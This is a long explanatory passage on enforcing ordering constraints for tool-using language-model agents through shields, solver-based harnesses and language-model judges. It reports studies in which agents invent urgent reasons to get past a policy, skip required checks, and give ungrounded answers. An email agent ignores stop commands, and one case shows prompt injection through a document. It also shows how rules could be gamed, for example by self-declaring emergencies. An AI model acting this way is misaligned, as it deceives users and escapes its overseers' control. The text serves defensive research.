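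The training set had 300 examples, built from 15 short procedures that involved branches, loops and lists and were three to eight calls long. The tools did simple integer arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so the model couldn't guess their order from the names. The model made 16 attempts at each example, 4,800 in all, and learned from them with GRPO.

| Test set | Compliance before | Compliance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
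|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained procedures, new values | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| The same with extra calls | 0.619 | 0.769 | 12.0% | 46.0% |
| Two procedures left out of training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Trained procedures, renamed tools | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The gains on new procedures and renamed tools suggest that the model learned something general about following instructions in order. On the full benchmark, which contains longer procedures with up to 50 required calls, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 because the trained model stopped cycling through its tools and repeatedly breaking the same ordering constraints. This accounts for some of the improvement in compliance. On the four smaller test sets, the number of calls hardly changed, so the model must have improved the calls themselves.

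Accuracy on nested loops with branching stayed at 0%. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the compliance reward gives the model nothing to learn from if it can't produce even part of the procedure. On a simpler nested loop, accuracy fell from 85.7% (six of seven examples) to 14.3% (one of seven). After training, the model attempted the inner loop and failed. Before training, it had passed with very short traces that never carried out the inner loop, so Elkoussy and Perez describe those successes as nearly vacuous.

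The experiment compares the untrained model only with one trained on all three reward terms, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the compliance score rather than from the rewards for correct answers or similarity to the reference sequence.

### What partial credit lets an agent trade

If the reward depended only on the final answer and each attempt had a 4.8% chance of success, 46% of GRPO's groups of 16 attempts would contain no correct answer, and the model would learn nothing from them. Even in those groups, a compliance score would distinguish an attempt that completed three steps from one that completed two.

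The same property means that a model can gain more reward from a violation than it loses. In a worked example from Elkoussy and Perez, the constraints for one task have a total weight of 46.5. Breaking the sequence constraint, which has a weight of 4, lowers the score by 4/46.5, or 0.086. The score makes up half the reward, so the reward falls by 0.043. A correct answer earns 0.225 more than a wrong one in the right format. Ignoring the distance term, a model would gain by breaking the order whenever this raised its chance of a correct answer by more than 19 percentage points. A wrong order usually breaks at least one pairwise constraint as well, which raises the loss to 0.075 and the break-even point to 33 points.

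The distance term helps, but the reward strongly discourages ordering mistakes only when the model gets nearly everything else right. Swapping two neighbouring calls to different tools in an otherwise perfect attempt raises d from 0 to 2, which lowers the reward by another 0.216. The total loss then exceeds the value of a correct answer. If d is already 4 because of other mistakes, a swap that raises it to 6 lowers the reward by only 0.004.

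A designer could raise the weight of the sequence constraint from 4 to 400, so that breaking it would remove 90% of the score. All the other constraints together would then account for less than 10%, and most of the partial credit would disappear.

A model can also break the order more often than its average score suggests. Without any fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 0.735 for compliance on the benchmark and answered 94% of tasks correctly, but it passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. A hospital would want to know the share of episodes with unchecked advice, which neither compliance nor accuracy measures. The next section describes how the same constraints can also block calls before they run.

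### When nothing enforces the rule

An agent that has to work without a shield has only its training to protect it, and the Snake experiment by Könighofer and colleagues showed that learning under a shield is poor preparation for that. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* concludes that an agent trained with a post-shield may still have unsafe actions in its final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training.

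Fading the shield out gradually works better than removing it at once, as described earlier. Carr and colleagues suggest fading out shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not dangerous. Unchecked medical advice can be dangerous, so their suggestion doesn't apply to it.

Even a policy that has learned to be safe may be safe only under familiar conditions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a learned policy without a shield was safe in all 100 test runs in its original environment. In a modified environment, it still earned good rewards but was almost never safe. A shielded policy was safe in every run in both environments, although it earned less than the unshielded policy in the original environment. Similarly, a hospital might redesign its record system and confuse the assistant's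 network. The shield would still block unchecked advice as long as the monitor received correct reports of checks.

Testing can't fully replace this protection. If an assistant gives no unchecked advice in 100 independent test episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, and the result applies only to the conditions tested.

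A designer can use both approaches. Rewards can teach the assistant to check on its own, so the shield rarely has to intervene, and the shield can catch the cases where the training fails.

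## Do ordering constraints work for tool-using language models?

So far, the assistant has chosen from three actions. A language model instead acts by writing text, which may include tool calls. A tool call, such as `check_record(patient="Anna")`, names a function and gives the values, or arguments, to pass to it. The software around the model, called a harness, can run the call and return the result to the model, or block the call and return a message. Ordering constraints suit this setup well because every call goes through the harness, which can use it to keep a monitor up to date.

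However, the number of possible actions is much larger. An argument can be any string, so nobody can list the forbidden calls in advance, and the harness has to evaluate each call as it arrives. The rules also tend to come as prose in a policy document written for human staff. Either someone translates them into formulas, which the next section covers, or another language model interprets the prose directly.

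The biggest difference from most of the earlier experiments is that the model has usually finished training, whereas those agents learned with a shield or mask in place. The harnesses below constrain a model whose weights do not change, so tests of them cannot show whether blocking helps or hinders learning. They resemble a shield added after training, which hurt some agents because their learned strategies conflicted with it. A language model has an advantage over those agents because it can read why the harness blocked a call and try something else in the same episode.

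### How often models break the order on their own

Elkoussy and Perez ran each of seven models 360 times without a harness on their benchmark of arithmetic procedures, described in the previous section. The table shows the share of checks each model passed for three kinds of constraint, and its share of correct answers.

| Model | Whole sequence | Order of pairs | Number of calls | Correct answers |
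|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 81% | 89% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 60% | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 49% | 94% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 31% | 95% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 25% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 14% | 87% | 33% |

Elkoussy and Perez checked six kinds of constraint, and every model did worst at following the whole sequence. Most models picked the right tools, gave them the right arguments and called them the right number of times, but in the wrong order. Elkoussy and Perez think many of these failures are shortcuts that models take when a procedure becomes laborious. A model may send several calls at once when they should run one after another, or skip a lookup and rely on memory.

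These figures probably overstate how often a model would skip a single check. The sequence constraint covers up to 50 calls, and one mistake violates it. A model that got each of 20 steps right 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time. The model also can't tell from the tools' names why the order matters.

Strong models do better on more realistic tasks. Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy that includes ordering rules, such as identifying the customer before opening an order, and other rules, such as which payment method may receive a refund. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the whole policy in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks, and GPT-5 did about the same. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed it in 23% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. All three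 models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Another experiment by Elkoussy and Perez is closer to the advice rule. They asked models where in a code repository a given function was defined, and told them to read the source code before answering. An answer counted as grounded only if every file and function it named appeared in a file the model had read. Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, and none of those answers were grounded. A stricter prompt told the models to refuse if they had not found the answer in the code. This model's share of grounded answers rose to 3.7%, but 92% of those were refusals, which count as grounded only vacuously because they name no files or functions.

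A model can also lose an instruction partway through a task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads research on superintelligence alignment and safety at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox. According to her post, reproduced by Willison (2026), it kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone, and she had to run to her computer to halt it. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction, in which an agent shortens its working text to make room for more, and writes that the instruction to wait was lost in the process. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, likewise writes that the agent's memory system dropped the instruction.

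Yue's instruction was an ordering constraint. For every message m:

`always (delete(m) implies once approve(m))`

The instruction failed because it existed only in the text the model was reading. A monitor stores its state outside that text, so compaction can't erase it. But a harness would still have had to recognise the deletions. OpenClaw made them through terminal commands, so a rule about a tool named "delete" would have missed them. The approval would also have to come from Yue herself. In their tests, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's approval in the trace. If the model can call such a tool without having received approval, the record is little evidence that the customer approved.

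### Checking each call with a solver

Kamath and colleagues call their harness Agent-C. Its Before rules, introduced earlier, allow a call only if an earlier call meets certain conditions. When the model proposes a call, the harness works through four steps:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments and checks that each argument has the right type.
2. It looks up any facts the rules refer to, such as who owns an order, without changing anything.
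3. It adds the call to the trace, then translates the trace and the rules into a single logical formula.
4. A solver called Z3 searches for a way to continue the trace that satisfies every rule. If it finds one, the call runs. Otherwise the harness discards the call and the model writes another.

Suppose the assistant has checked only Ben's record and proposes advice for Anna. The formula requires it to check Anna's record before giving that advice. No later action can make up for the missing check, so the harness discards the call.

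The solver checks whether at least one continuation complies, whereas a shield requires that the agent be able to comply whatever the environment does. For example, a rule might require an assistant that accepts a case to eventually advise, but allow it to advise only after a successful check. The solver allows the call that accepts the case because the record system could answer. A shield that treated the environment as adversarial would block the call because the record system might never answer. The two tests agree for a plain ordering rule, since the assistant can always comply by not advising.

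How the model rewrites a rejected call depends on whether Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities. With an open model, Agent-C can read the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it can go back to the start of the rejected call and steer the model away from repeating it. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal all these probabilities, so the harness has to ask again from the beginning. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks with the first method and 37% with the second. The first method also used 40% fewer output tokens. If the model runs out of attempts, the harness adds an error message to the conversation and lets the model continue.

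With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in 100% of tasks. The table shows how often each model did so without Agent-C, and how often it completed the task without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy alone | Completed alone | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
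| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% score follows from the design, since the harness runs only calls that satisfy the rules. An agent that made no calls would also score 100%, so completion rates are a better measure of whether the harness is useful. On the airline tasks, Sonnet's violations fell from 30% of tasks to none, but it completed only 1.5 percentage points more of them, so Agent-C mostly turned violations into unfinished tasks. Qwen3-32B gained much more, completing about twice as many tasks as before.

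Kamath and colleagues' headline figures include 34 adversarial tasks as well as the ordinary ones. They report that the share of tasks in which the model followed the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Pooling only the ordinary tasks in the table gives lower completion rates, which rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Completion rose by three to five points with or without the adversarial tasks.

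In the adversarial tasks, a customer asks for something the policy forbids. One customer wants a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order, and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. Sonnet tried to send it, although its instructions forbade it. Without Agent-C, Sonnet followed the policy in four of the 17 adversarial retail tasks, and the customer achieved the forbidden goal in five. With Agent-C, no customer succeeded against any model.

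Qwen3-32B completed 38.7% of the airline tasks with AgentSpec, an older harness that applies hand-written rules, and 35.8% with Agent-C. But AgentSpec let the model break the policy in about a fifth of the tasks. Agent-C also increased the model's average task time, from 333 seconds without a harness to 480.

### Warning the model or ending the run

Earlier examples showed that what a harness does after blocking a call matters a lot for a learning agent. Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses on models that were already trained. In "block-and-warn", the harness blocks the call and explains the violation. If the model's very next call is identical, the harness treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. "Soft-block" allows no override, and the harness ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

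| Model | Compliance: alone | Warning | Termination | Correct: alone | Warning | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
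| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Warnings improved the compliance score, which covers all six kinds of constraint, in five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez write that termination was the worst setting for four models, but in their figures it was worst for only three (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi). Part of the drop in scores under termination may come from the scoring method, since a run that ends early is missing required calls.

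Ordering improved more consistently. Both settings raised the pass rate for the whole sequence in all seven models, and warnings raised Gemma-4-31B's from 29% to 91%.

Warnings lowered the share of correct answers in five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had been getting right answers from calls in the wrong order. The warnings aren't worth this loss of accuracy on arithmetic tasks, but they might be in a hospital, because correct advice given without a check still breaks the rule.

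Block-and-warn is not a sound shield, because an assistant could give unchecked advice by proposing it twice in a row. Models repeated the blocked call after only about 1% of sequence warnings and 4% of warnings about arguments. But these figures count only identical calls made immediately after the warning, so a model that rotated among three blocked calls would appear to heed every warning. Gemma-4-26B received about 49,000 sequence warnings in 360 runs, or more than 130 per run, which suggests that it often replaced one forbidden call with another.

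### Naming a call that makes progress

A model told only which actions are forbidden can get stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found this to be the most common failure of existing harnesses. In one of its tasks, a user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight, which company policy forbids without an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. Without a harness, agents often invented an urgent reason.

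In another task, the harness was DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against a written policy. It blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless flight searches, because it wrongly classified them as needing the user's confirmation first. The agent, Gemma 4, cycled through the same three calls until it ran out of steps. DynaGuard's input included only the calls that had run, so it had no record of the calls it had already blocked.

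MENTOR blocks unsafe calls and also suggests a permitted one. Before deployment, a language model translates the policy manual into temporal-logic formulas and limits on call arguments. Software then turns the formulas into a game like those used for shields, and marks which calls in each state would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the agent closer to finishing its duties. STARs use the same structure to guide a robot.

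If the agent proposes advice for Anna before checking her record, MENTOR blocks the call and returns the rule with an instruction to call `check_record(patient="Anna")` first. If the agent has chosen a permitted tool but a forbidden argument, a solver finds an acceptable value, such as economy class instead of business. A safe call that brings the agent no closer to finishing still runs, but the agent gets a reminder of what remains to be done. MENTOR also stops the agent from ending the task while a duty is outstanding, which deals with vacuous compliance. In the main tests, however, the agent could stop after 25 calls even if it had not finished.

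Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and measured how often all five runs succeeded. The table shows this for two commercial models.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Treating patients in a fictional clinic | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
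| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are five to eight points, so some of Haiku's smaller gains could be chance. Weaker models gained the most. On a separate set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) went from 0% to 76%, while the larger Qwen3.6 went from 82% to 90%.

Comparing MENTOR with AgentSpec helps show how much the suggestions contribute, because Anand and colleagues used the same translation process to write AgentSpec's rules. On single runs of the workplace tasks, Llama succeeded 34% of the time with AgentSpec and 61% with MENTOR, and Gemma 4 succeeded 69% and 84% of the time. Qwen3.6 did slightly better with AgentSpec, at 84% compared with 79%. So guidance seems to help most when a model would not work out the next step itself. However, MENTOR also handles arguments and free-text results differently, which may account for some of the difference.

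Checking the order of calls is also not enough, because a model can make calls in the right order and ignore what they return. In a set of hospital-intake tasks, the agent had to look up details such as a patient's insurance status and then use the results to register the patient. When Qwen3 ran without a shield, 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes included a registration whose details didn't match the lookups. The benchmark's scoring program missed these mismatches because it doesn't read the calls' arguments. With MENTOR's text feedback, no successful run had a mismatch, because one rule required the details to match.

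### When the model ignores the advice

Advice works only if the model follows it. In one task from the fictional clinic, the agent had to check the inventory before treating a patient's low magnesium with suitable food. On its own, Llama 3.1 always gave the patient milk without checking. When MENTOR blocked this and named the inventory check as the next step, Llama tried other calls, then proposed the milk again, and the run ended with the patient untreated.

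Anand and colleagues' second method, for open models, applies the probability adjustment from STARs as the model writes a call. It rules out forbidden continuations and makes helpful ones more likely each time the model doesn't choose them. In the clinic task, Llama could no longer write the call that gave the patient milk. It instead checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

Across the four sets of tasks in the table, this method raised how often Llama succeeded five times out of five from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. On the banking tasks, however, Llama did worse with adjusted probabilities (43%) than with text feedback alone (76%). Tool names can share their first tokens, as `book_flight` and `book_train` do, so the software can block a token only if every call it could lead to is forbidden. The software also adjusts each argument separately, which can still produce a forbidden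 combination, so MENTOR checks the finished call as well. Engineers have to adapt the software to each model's format for tool calls.

### Language models as judges

Agent-C and MENTOR apply fixed rules to decide whether a call may run, while DynaGuard lets a second language model decide. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a commercial version of this approach that Google offers as a preview. A company writes its rules in plain language, and a language model compares each proposed call with those rules and with what the user asked for. If the call fails either test, the harness replaces it with a denial message. Google Cloud contrasts this with ordinary access permissions, which are static.

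A judge can catch actions that an ordering constraint can't. In Google's example, an agent reads a document with hidden instructions to delete a folder of drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. An ordering constraint would not help unless someone had thought to require approval for deletions.

But Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary, and recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them. This is a particular problem for ordering constraints, because a sequence of actions either satisfies them or doesn't. A monitor records that a check has happened, while a judge has to infer this from the conversation each time.

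DynaGuard shows how this can go wrong. In one workplace task from Anand and colleagues, the agent had to scan software for vulnerabilities before installing it, then archive the scan report. In one run, DynaGuard correctly blocked the installation until the scan was done. In another, the agent completed every step, but DynaGuard repeatedly flagged the report as unarchived and prevented the agent from finishing. Across all the workplace tasks, every open model succeeded less often with DynaGuard than with no harness. Qwen3's success rate, for example, fell from 62% to 34% on single runs.

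Kamath and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on their retail tasks. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 77% of tasks, up from 38%, but it completed only 10% without a violation, down from 26%. In some of the remaining violations, the agent acted out of order, opening a customer's account before identifying the customer. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard, and a more capable judge would probably make fewer mistakes.

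MENTOR combines the two approaches. A language model converts the user's request and any free-text results into fixed labels, such as whether a distance is under 500 kilometres. Fixed rules then decide whether a call may run. Success can depend heavily on the quality of the labels. On the clinic tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs 80% of the time when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, and at most 7% of the time when small open models did it without extra training. Using a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised this to 68%. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference.

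For the advice assistant, a labeller might check whether the retrieved record belongs to the right patient, and the monitor would use that label to allow or block advice. The monitor would apply the rule consistently, but a wrong label could still allow advice based on another patient's record.

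## What can go wrong when every constraint is obeyed?

An assistant reads a record that lists a penicillin allergy, then recommends penicillin. The trace is "check, advise", which satisfies the ordering constraint, so a shield would not intervene. The hospital wanted the check so that the advice would suit the patient, but the formula specifies only the order of the two actions. Elkoussy and Perez warn that a high compliance score does not make a badly specified procedure safe.

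### Checks that protect nobody

In the penicillin case, the faulty rule is

`always (advise(p) implies once check(p))`

The repair is to name the drug d in the advice and make the rule depend on what the check returned:

`always (advise(p, d) implies once clear(p, d))`

Here `clear(p, d)` holds when a check of patient p's record succeeds and shows no reason to avoid d. The customer-lookup rule from Kamath and colleagues also requires the lookup to succeed, so a lookup that returns an error doesn't permit the actions that depend on it.

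In the hospital-intake tasks described earlier, 48% of Llama 3.1's apparently successful runs included a registration that contradicted what the agent had looked up, and Qwen3's share was higher. Anand and colleagues found that the benchmark missed these contradictions partly because its test version of the registration tool ignored the details the agent entered and returned the stored correct answer. A real registration system could have stored the wrong insurance status.

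An agent can also supply the missing evidence itself. Suppose the hospital waives the check in emergencies:

`always (advise(p) implies (once check(p) or emergency(p)))`

If the assistant fills in the emergency field, it can waive every check. Agents did something similar in the flight-booking task, where they invented urgent reasons for business class. The language-model judge DynaGuard blocked the invented reason in ten runs and allowed it in two. Anand and colleagues' harness accepts an urgent reason only if the user's request contains one. Similarly, `emergency(p)` should come from a triage nurse's entry, not from the assistant's call.

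A check of the wrong record is harder to notice. Attaching the patient to both actions, as in the first formula, stops Anna's check from unlocking advice for Ben. But if `check(p)` only compares the name that the assistant typed, and two patients are called Anna Smith, the assistant can open the wrong file and still comply. Kamath and colleagues' ownership condition suggests the repair, where r is the record that the system returned:

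`always (advise(p) implies once (check(r) and owner(r) = p))`

Anand and colleagues' travel rules track each pair of origin and destination separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Without this separation, the rules would also forbid too much, because one short route would rule out flights on every route. In their language, a rule writer who attaches a route to an event must also compare that route with the call's arguments to restrict the event to it, and this step is easy to forget.

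The corrected penicillin rule still has a fault, because `once` accepts any earlier clear result. If a first check finds no allergy and a second check finds one, the first still unlocks the advice. Anand and colleagues' language has a function, `last`, that retrieves the most recent matching event. In temporal logic, the repair is

`always (advise(p, d) implies ((not warns(p, d) and not changed(p)) since clear(p, d)))`

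where `warns(p, d)` means that a check returned a reason to avoid d.

Some changes may not reach the monitor. Kamath and colleagues' harness reads the tools' current state just before each call, so it could look up the allergy directly in the record system. They assume that no other process alters that state in the meantime, but a nurse might save an edit between the lookup and the advice. The record system could prevent this problem by numbering each version of a record and rejecting advice based on an old one.

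### Complying by refusing

Elkoussy and Perez's code-repository test, described earlier, shows how refusals can inflate a compliance score. An answer counted as grounded if everything it named had appeared in a tool's output, so a refusal that named nothing passed vacuously. They asked three models 160 questions about 16 Python projects, asking each question twice under each prompt. The table shows each outcome as a share of all answers.

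| Model and prompt | Correct and grounded | Correct, not grounded | Grounded, not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 4.1% | 3.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, ordinary | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 0.3% | 59.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.7% |

The strict prompt told the models to refuse if they had found no answer. Under it, Gemma's grounded share rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4 points of that were correct answers. Elkoussy and Perez report that most of the added grounded answers were refusals. Refusing is reasonable for a model that has found nothing, but these models had tools for reading the files. The larger Qwen model gave more unsupported correct answers under the strict prompt than under the ordinary one. A ranking by grounding alone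 would put the smallest model first, although it answered only about one question in ten correctly.

The grounding rule is also weak when the model does answer, because a name can appear in a tool's output without supporting the claim made about it. A second language model that read the full traces judged only 6.4% of answers to be supported, although 20.9% satisfied the rule.

For the advice assistant, a duty to finish would rule out turning every patient away:

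`eventually (advised(p) or handed_over(p))`

The second option is necessary because a record may show that no advice from the assistant would be safe. Anand and colleagues recommend writing such exceptions into the formula, and in their system a failed call does not discharge a duty. But the assistant could now hand over every patient immediately, so the handover needs a condition too:

`always (handed_over(p) implies once (warning(p) or failed_check(p)))`

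An assistant could still get around this by mistyping names until a check fails. Hospital staff could catch that by reviewing a sample of the handovers.

### Turning prose into formulas

People often make mistakes when they write these rules. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. The error rate was 47% in a class of 57 students, 28% among 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 47% among 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

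The most common mistake was to leave out "always". For the advice rule, that leaves

`advise implies once check`

which constrains only the first step. An assistant that waits one turn and then gives unchecked advice satisfies it.

People made fewer errors (15–24%) when translating formulas into English. But half the class and nine of the 11 students who reasoned aloud confused "until" with "weak until". Someone who confuses the two could approve a formula without knowing whether it requires a check or only forbids advice before one.

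Language models can write the formulas instead. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, more than 90% of the LTL formulas they produce are syntactically valid, but far fewer capture the intended meaning. Errors persist for new or ambiguous requirements even when the software asks the user to clarify. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from software documents. They concluded that such models are becoming useful assistants for drafting formulas in a partly automated process. A valid formula can still mean something quite different from the rule it came from. Reversing the implication in the advice rule, for example, gives

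`always (once check implies advise)`

This permits unchecked advice and forbids checking, because the assistant is not advising at the moment it checks.

Much of the difficulty is in matching words to events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures this separately from translating the logic. For example, a model has to turn "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" into `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`. When placeholders replaced such phrases, a small specialised model translated the logic with 100% accuracy on all three datasets. But the best OpenAI model tested on each dataset matched only 82% of phrases to the right event in search-and-rescue tasks, 70% in traffic control and 34% in a warehouse.

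The best complete system translated 46–60% of sentences correctly. Even those figures may be too high, because they are close to the share of formulas that accepted one compliant trace and rejected one violating trace, and a wrong formula can pass that test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. Elkoussy and Perez avoid the matching problem by writing constraints directly in terms of tool names and arguments, but this requires experts to write them.

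Anand and colleagues use three language-model agents to translate a manual:

1. A translator writes the formulas and the limits on arguments.
2. An evaluator writes example traces and labels each one as compliant or not, according to the manual.
3. An ordinary program runs the formulas on the traces and reports every disagreement.
4. The translator corrects the formula or contests the label, and an orchestrator settles any remaining disputes by consulting the manual.

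The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Comparing verdicts on traces gives equivalent formulas the same result, however differently they are written. Language models that compare formulas directly can miss that equivalence. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, found that the strongest commercial models were the least reliable judges of translations because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases. That work dealt with requirements for multi-agent systems, and its best translators were right 84–86% of the time.

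The loop can still miss an error that both the translator and the evaluator make. If both take "check the record" to mean any patient's record, their formulas and labels will agree despite the mistake. Anand and colleagues therefore describe agreement as evidence rather than proof.

The choice of translator can greatly affect the success rate. Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the workplace tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, 68% with rules from GPT-5.5, and 34% with rules from Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8. On the retail tasks the differences were smaller, and Claude Sonnet's rules gave the best result.

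Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the retail policy without such a loop. With these rules, Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every task and completed 42% of tasks, the same results as with hand-written rules. The generated rules included some checks that the rules for other tools already covered. The test used only ordinary customers, so it could have missed a gap in the rules that only a dishonest customer would exploit.

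A clinician who can't read LTL can still say whether a short episode is acceptable. The hospital could show its clinicians example episodes, including one where the assistant checks the wrong Anna Smith and one where it ignores a warning, and compare their answers with the formula's results.

### Deciding whether an event happened

A correct formula still fails if the monitor receives the wrong events. When a tool returns free text, a language model often has to decide whether the text counts as, for example, a successful check. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, recommend using the model only for this labelling and checking the order of events with logic. In their experiments, small models used as labellers matched or beat frontier models that judged whole traces by themselves. Models reasoned less well about order when events were further apart and when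 there were more constraints.

However, labels can depend on wording. To produce training data, Anand and colleagues had a model reword 160 texts three times each. GPT-4.1 gave 39 of the 480 new versions, about one in 12, a different label from the original. Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning.

Under an ordering constraint, if the labeller misses a real check, the monitor blocks the advice and the assistant can check again. Reporting a check that never happened is more dangerous, because `once` then stays true and the monitor allows all later advice to that patient. If the labeller mistakes an unrelated result for a check 1% of the time, the chance of wrongly unlocking advice at least once in 20 unrelated results is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The hospital can reduce this risk by reading patient numbers and error codes directly from the record system, and by treating uncertain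 labels as failed checks.

Some events never reach the labeller. Anand and colleagues' harness inspects tool calls but not the agent's ordinary text, so an assistant that types its advice into a chat message without calling `advise` never triggers the rule. To prevent this, the hospital would have to make `advise` the only way to message a patient.

### Stopping halfway

Blocking an action is safe only if the situation it leaves behind is safe. Suppose the assistant is moving a patient from one drug to another, under the rule

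`always (start_new(p) implies once check(p))`

The assistant stops the old drug, and then the record system fails. The shield blocks the new drug, so the assistant obeys the rule but the patient has no medicine.

Elkoussy and Perez raise this problem for procedures whose steps are hard to undo, such as multi-part transactions. They argue that the task should determine whether to respond to a violation by blocking, warning, rolling back or calling a person. Their experiments used arithmetic tools with nothing to roll back, so they did not measure how much harm interruptions cause.

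One remedy is to require the check before the first step that matters, and to add a duty to leave the patient with some treatment or in someone's care:

`always (stop_old(p) implies once check(p))`

`always (stop_old(p) implies eventually (started_new(p) or restarted_old(p) or handed_over(p)))`

Harnesses differ in how well they can enforce such a duty. Kamath and colleagues' After rule can require a later call but cannot refer to its result, so a failed attempt to restart the old drug would satisfy the rule. If their agent tries to finish before fulfilling a duty, the session ends with an error status, and their proof of compliance covers only sessions that end normally. Anand and colleagues' harness can require a successful outcome, as it does for flight bookings.

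Restarting the old drug is a form of rollback. It must not depend on a new check, or the same failure of the record system would block it too. Rollback cannot undo a dose the patient has already swallowed.

When neither drug is an option, a person has to take over. In Kamath and colleagues' PayPal refund example, the agent with the harness passed the case to a human. A patient without medicine may not be able to wait for an answer as a customer seeking a refund can, so `handed_over(p)` should become true only when a clinician accepts the case, not when the assistant sends the request.
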